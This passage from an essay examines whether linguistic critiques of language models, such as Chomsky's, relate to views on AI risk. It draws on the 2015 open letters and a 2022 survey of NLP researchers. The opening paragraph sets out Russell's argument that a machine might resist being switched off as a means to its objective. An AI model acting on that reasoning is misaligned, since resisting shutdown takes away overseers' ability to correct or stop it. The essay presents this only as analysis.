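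Russell argues that a machine doesn't have to fear death to resist being switched off. It might resist as a means to something else, because it can't achieve any objective once it is off. The argument applies to a machine that plans far enough ahead and has an objective that doesn't include letting people switch it off. How often training produces such machines is an empirical question about their aims, and someone could take either side without having any view on universal grammar.

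### What Chomsky and Norvig signed

In July 2015, researchers at an AI conference in Buenos Aires released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Chomsky as a signatory. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) counts over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories by the day after the release. The total later reached 20,171.

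The letter, reprinted by Stop Killer Robots (2015), defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria. It says that such weapons could be feasible "within years, not decades" and predicts that they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They need no rare materials, so armies could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would eventually reach terrorists and dictators.

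Chomsky could sign the letter and still dismiss the singularity. A quadcopter can recognize faces without a child's creativity, and it needs no bad intentions of its own if the dictators and terrorists the letter mentions are using it. His signature does show that he didn't take AI's limits to mean it was harmless.

Another supporter of the ban, Peter Asaro, treated the lack of understanding as a danger in itself. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American that August, he argued that even advanced algorithms would lack the "situational understanding" to judge whether using force was appropriate. International law requires people who fire weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and to use proportionate force, and a weapon that understands less will be worse at both. But better understanding would answer only part of Asaro's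 argument, because a weapon that understood everything could also obey a dictator's orders more effectively.

Norvig had signed a different letter that January. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". His name is on the list published with the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and in the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter attributes part of AI's recent success to probabilistic representations and statistical learning, the methods Norvig had defended against Chomsky four years earlier.

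People could sign the letter without accepting the argument that AI is dangerous, however. It mentions only avoiding "potential pitfalls", and the signatories included Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, AI researchers whom Russell later criticized for playing down the danger. The textbook Norvig wrote with Russell is better evidence that Norvig took the possibility of danger seriously. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published before the MIT panel, discusses whether the success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

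The two letters don't correspond to the two sides of the dispute about language. Chomsky signed the letter with the more specific warning, and Norvig signed the one that grew out of the case for AI risk. Neither letter addresses whether machines understand language.

### Language as a sign of what was coming

Before ChatGPT, people who argued that AI was dangerous usually treated language understanding as something machines had yet to achieve. In 2014 Bostrom described a common view that it was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence. On that view, anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would probably have built one that could do everything else people can do, or be very close to doing so.

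Bostrom shared Chomsky's low opinion of the machines of the time. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he called machines "very bad at thinking" outside certain narrow domains. But he thought there was little information about how long this would last, so people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. He also said that superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen. He and Chomsky disagreed about risk because Chomsky treated the lack of any known route to intelligence as a reason to dismiss the warnings, while Bostrom treated it as uncertainty about when intelligence would arrive.

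Russell didn't rest his argument on language models either. His 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, lists language and common sense among the areas where AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs. A review in The Next Web said he understood what current AI could and couldn't do. In an interview that the writer Martin Ford published as *Stuart J. Russell*, he had also said it would be a "huge mistake" to equate AI with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Showing that one method was inadequate would therefore not have answered his argument, because developers could turn to others.

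The best argument that the critique made AI less worrying combines it with Bostrom's view. If dangerous AI requires adult-level understanding of language, and models trained on text can never have it, then people had no reason to fear those models, however large they became. This argument is valid, but once the models could use language well, anyone who had accepted the first assumption should have concluded that human-level AI was close.

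Few people seem to have reasoned this way in public, and the order of events made it harder to do so. ChatGPT could hold a conversation in 2022 while it was still bad at much of what educated adults can do. People could conclude either that it didn't really understand language or that language was easier than Bostrom's contemporaries had thought. Later models' success in mathematics and programming suggests that conversation was an early sign of more general ability, although the other abilities took a few years to follow.

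Gwern complained in 2020 that AI researchers had no coherent idea of which specific achievements should cause alarm. He called their comments on risk meaningless because they would say the same things in public whether or not larger networks kept getting more intelligent. The criticism is unfair to researchers who gave arguments about aims, because those arguments don't depend on scale. It applies better to Chomsky, whose argument was about capability. He named a four-year-old's creativity as the missing ability but gave no way to measure it.

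### Asking 327 language researchers

A 2022 survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, comes closest to testing whether people who doubted language models also worried less about AI. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. The survey ran in May and June, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed it, the researchers counted only the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of those eligible.

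| Statement, partly paraphrased | Agreed |
|---|---|
| "Some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense" | 51% |
| "Discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory" will be needed to solve some important practical problems | 50% |
| "It is plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could lead, before the century ends, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | 36% |

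The percentages leave out people who called a statement ill-posed, knew too little about it or preferred not to answer. The first statement is about what some model could do, so a person could agree with it and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything. The third is only about whether a catastrophe is plausible, and people might call a 1 percent chance or a 30 percent chance plausible. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too high a threshold, and others objected to describing AI systems as making decisions at all.

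Michael and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent work as a significant step towards AGI (0.42) and less likely to think that linguistic structure would be necessary (−0.38). So views about language were related to views about capability. This could be because the critique influenced people, or because some broader attitude to language models influenced both views.

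The survey doesn't report how strongly either opinion about language correlated with the answer about catastrophe. But it lists the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, and neither pair is among them. The weakest correlation on the list is 0.28, so the correlation for each pair must be between −0.28 and 0.28. Since $0.28^2\approx0.08$, a person's ranking on one question accounted for at most about 8 percent of the variation in rankings on the other.

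Combining the other results doesn't fill the gap. People who thought AI was moving towards AGI were also more likely to find a catastrophe plausible, but they may not have been the same people who thought models could understand language. If the correlation between views on AGI and catastrophe were 0.3, for example, the 0.42 correlation between views on understanding and AGI would allow the correlation between views on understanding and catastrophe to be anything from about −0.74 to 0.99.

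The differences between men and women count against a simple link between doubts about language models and less worry about AI. Among women, 37 percent thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58 percent of men, and 65 percent thought linguistic structure was necessary, compared with 42 percent of men. Yet 46 percent of women found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36 percent of respondents overall. However, group averages can hide the pattern among individuals, and the women also differed from the men on many questions of ethics.

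Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of opinions that tended to occur together. One set, which they labelled "Deep Learning Pessimism", combined the view that a catastrophe was plausible with the views that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value and that most work on explaining models was on the wrong track. This combination fits the idea that people who think nobody understands the models have more reason to worry about them. But the set accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variation in the answers, so it describes few people well.

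The survey's sample may not represent the field well. Americans made up 58 percent of it but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, and they were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that models could understand language (61 percent versus 31 percent). Respondents most often heard about the survey through Twitter.

### Whose estimate changed

There is hardly any evidence that the linguistic critique changed anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. Respondents to the 2022 survey answered only once and were not asked for their reasons. Futurism's headline presented the 2023 essay as reassuring, but that doesn't show that readers were reassured. Chomsky had dismissed the singularity since at least 2013, and he based his 2016 answer as much on 60 years of broken promises as on anything specific to language.

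Other language researchers who doubted the risk case gave different reasons. Pinker's was about aims. In a May 2019 lecture, Yorick Wilks, who spent his career working on language and computers, made two criticisms of Bostrom that didn't rely on the limits of statistical models. Wilks (2019) argued that engineers can always make a program faster by running more of it in parallel, so greater speed is little evidence that it is becoming more intelligent. He also doubted Bostrom's picture of superintelligence as the next step in a long rise in human intelligence, because researchers don't agree that human intelligence has been rising.

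To find out whether the critique affected estimates of AI risk, someone would have had to ask the same people about language models and about catastrophe, before and after they changed their minds about one of them. ChatGPT's release would have been a good opportunity, because within a few months it changed many people's views of what the models could do. If a researcher came to think that the models understood language and then raised their estimate of the risk, that would be evidence that their earlier doubt had kept the estimate low. If they raised it while still denying that the models understood anything, that would be evidence that the two questions had always been separate.
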